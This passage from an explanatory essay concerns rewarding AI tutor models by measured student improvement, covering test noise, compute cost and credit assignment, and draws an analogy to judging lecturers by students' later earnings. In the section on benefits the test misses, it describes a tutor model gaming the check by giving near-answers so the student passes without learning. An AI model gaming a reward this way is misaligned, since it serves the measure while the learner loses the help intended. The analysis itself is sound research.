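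Random errors at least tend to cancel over many updates, unlike a judge's consistent preference for neat answers. The noise is also smaller when the developer evaluates a whole helper instead of one hint. Over 500 problems like this one, the error in the average improvement would be about 1 point.

More testing reduces the noise but costs money. Xu and colleagues ran 1,500 updates, each with 16 problems and eight tutoring conversations per problem, for a total of 192,000 conversations. They tested the student eight times after each conversation, or about 1.5 million times in all. This is affordable with a student of 1.7 billion parameters. The user model in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* costs about a dollar per run, so with that model the tests alone would cost about 1.5 million dollars.

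Xu and colleagues gave credit only to messages that the student had accepted, which shortened conversations from 8.1 to 5.0 turns and cut the text generated by 38 per cent, with about the same success. Cetin and colleagues avoid the randomness of repeated attempts by calculating the probability that the student assigns to one known solution. Their method saves the most computation where a correct solution has a standard form, since a student may assign a low probability to one wording of an answer that it could give correctly in other words.

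### Benefits that the test misses

A reward for results reflects only what the test measures. Xu and colleagues test the student only on the problem it has just discussed. In the jacket example, their checking model would block "100 euros" and "80 ÷ 0.8", but the tutor could still say "divide the price by the share that remains". A student that follows this instruction gets the right answer but may still be unable to solve the next discount problem.

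Giving the user model a complete answer does no harm if the helper is right more often than the user model, and the user model either needs only one answer or will have the same helper next time. It becomes a problem when the user model must later work alone, or when the helper had an answer key during training that it won't have in use. In the second case, the helper will keep giving answers, but they will be its own guesses.

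A developer who wants the help to carry over can test the user model on a different problem of the same kind. Copying an answer is then useless, even without a checking model. The test also adds noise, because a lesson on one problem usually affects success on another less than success on the same one. In the ranking experiment by Cetin and colleagues, the reward used only the problem that the explanation covered, yet it predicted students' results on new problems. This suggests that a test on the same problem can sometimes be enough.

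The timing of the reward raises a similar difficulty. Advice to write tests before the program slows the first steps but may prevent a failure much later. A reward based on the next step would discourage such advice. Rewarding the finished task avoids this, but makes it hard to tell which piece of advice made the difference. Xu and colleagues give every accepted message in a conversation credit for the same final improvement, so a pointless message in a successful conversation gets as much credit as the one that helped.

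Universities that rewarded teachers for exam results instead of ratings would also have to choose which exams to count. At the Air Force Academy, professors who raised their students' scores in the current course tended to rank low on those students' results in follow-on courses, so rewarding current scores could have favoured the wrong professors.

### Keeping lecturers by their students' later earnings

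Warnick and colleagues used past records to simulate what would happen if a university judged lecturers by their students' earnings six years after the students entered college.

At Texas Tech, lecturers without long-term contracts were 4 percentage points more likely to be teaching there the next year if their ratings were one standard deviation higher. The chance of staying fell sharply for those in the bottom 5 per cent of ratings, although more than half of them still stayed. Value-added, whether to grades or to earnings, did not significantly predict who stayed.

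The simulation keeps the relation between a lecturer's rank and chance of staying, but ranks lecturers by value-added to earnings instead of ratings. An average lecturer replaces each one who leaves, and all lecturers with tenure or on the tenure track stay. Adjusted for noise in the value-added estimates, students' average earnings rise by 2.7 per cent. Changing the rule only for the bottom 5 per cent raises earnings by 2.2 per cent. In the same calculation, selecting by ratings changes earnings by 0.2 per cent or less.

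The gain is proportional to lecturers' effect on earnings, and the estimate of that effect, from Warnick and colleagues, is very large. They find that a lecturer one standard deviation better raises students' earnings by 17 per cent. In a more drastic version of the calculation, the university replaces every lecturer in the bottom 5 per cent, and the median student's earnings rise by about 30 per cent. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the estimate is too high or that the calculation is wrong to assume that gains from separate courses simply add up. If the true effect were half the estimate, the gain of 2.7 per cent would also fall by about half.

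The policy would also be too slow to be practical. A university would have to wait up to six years for the earnings of a lecturer's first students, while the simulation uses data from the whole period at once. Warnick and colleagues suggest using an earlier result that is related to earnings, or aiming for better grades the next semester. Either would speed up decisions, but a lecturer could do well on the substitute without raising earnings. The simulation can't show how often that would happen, because it assumes that lecturers keep teaching the same way when their jobs depend on a new measure.
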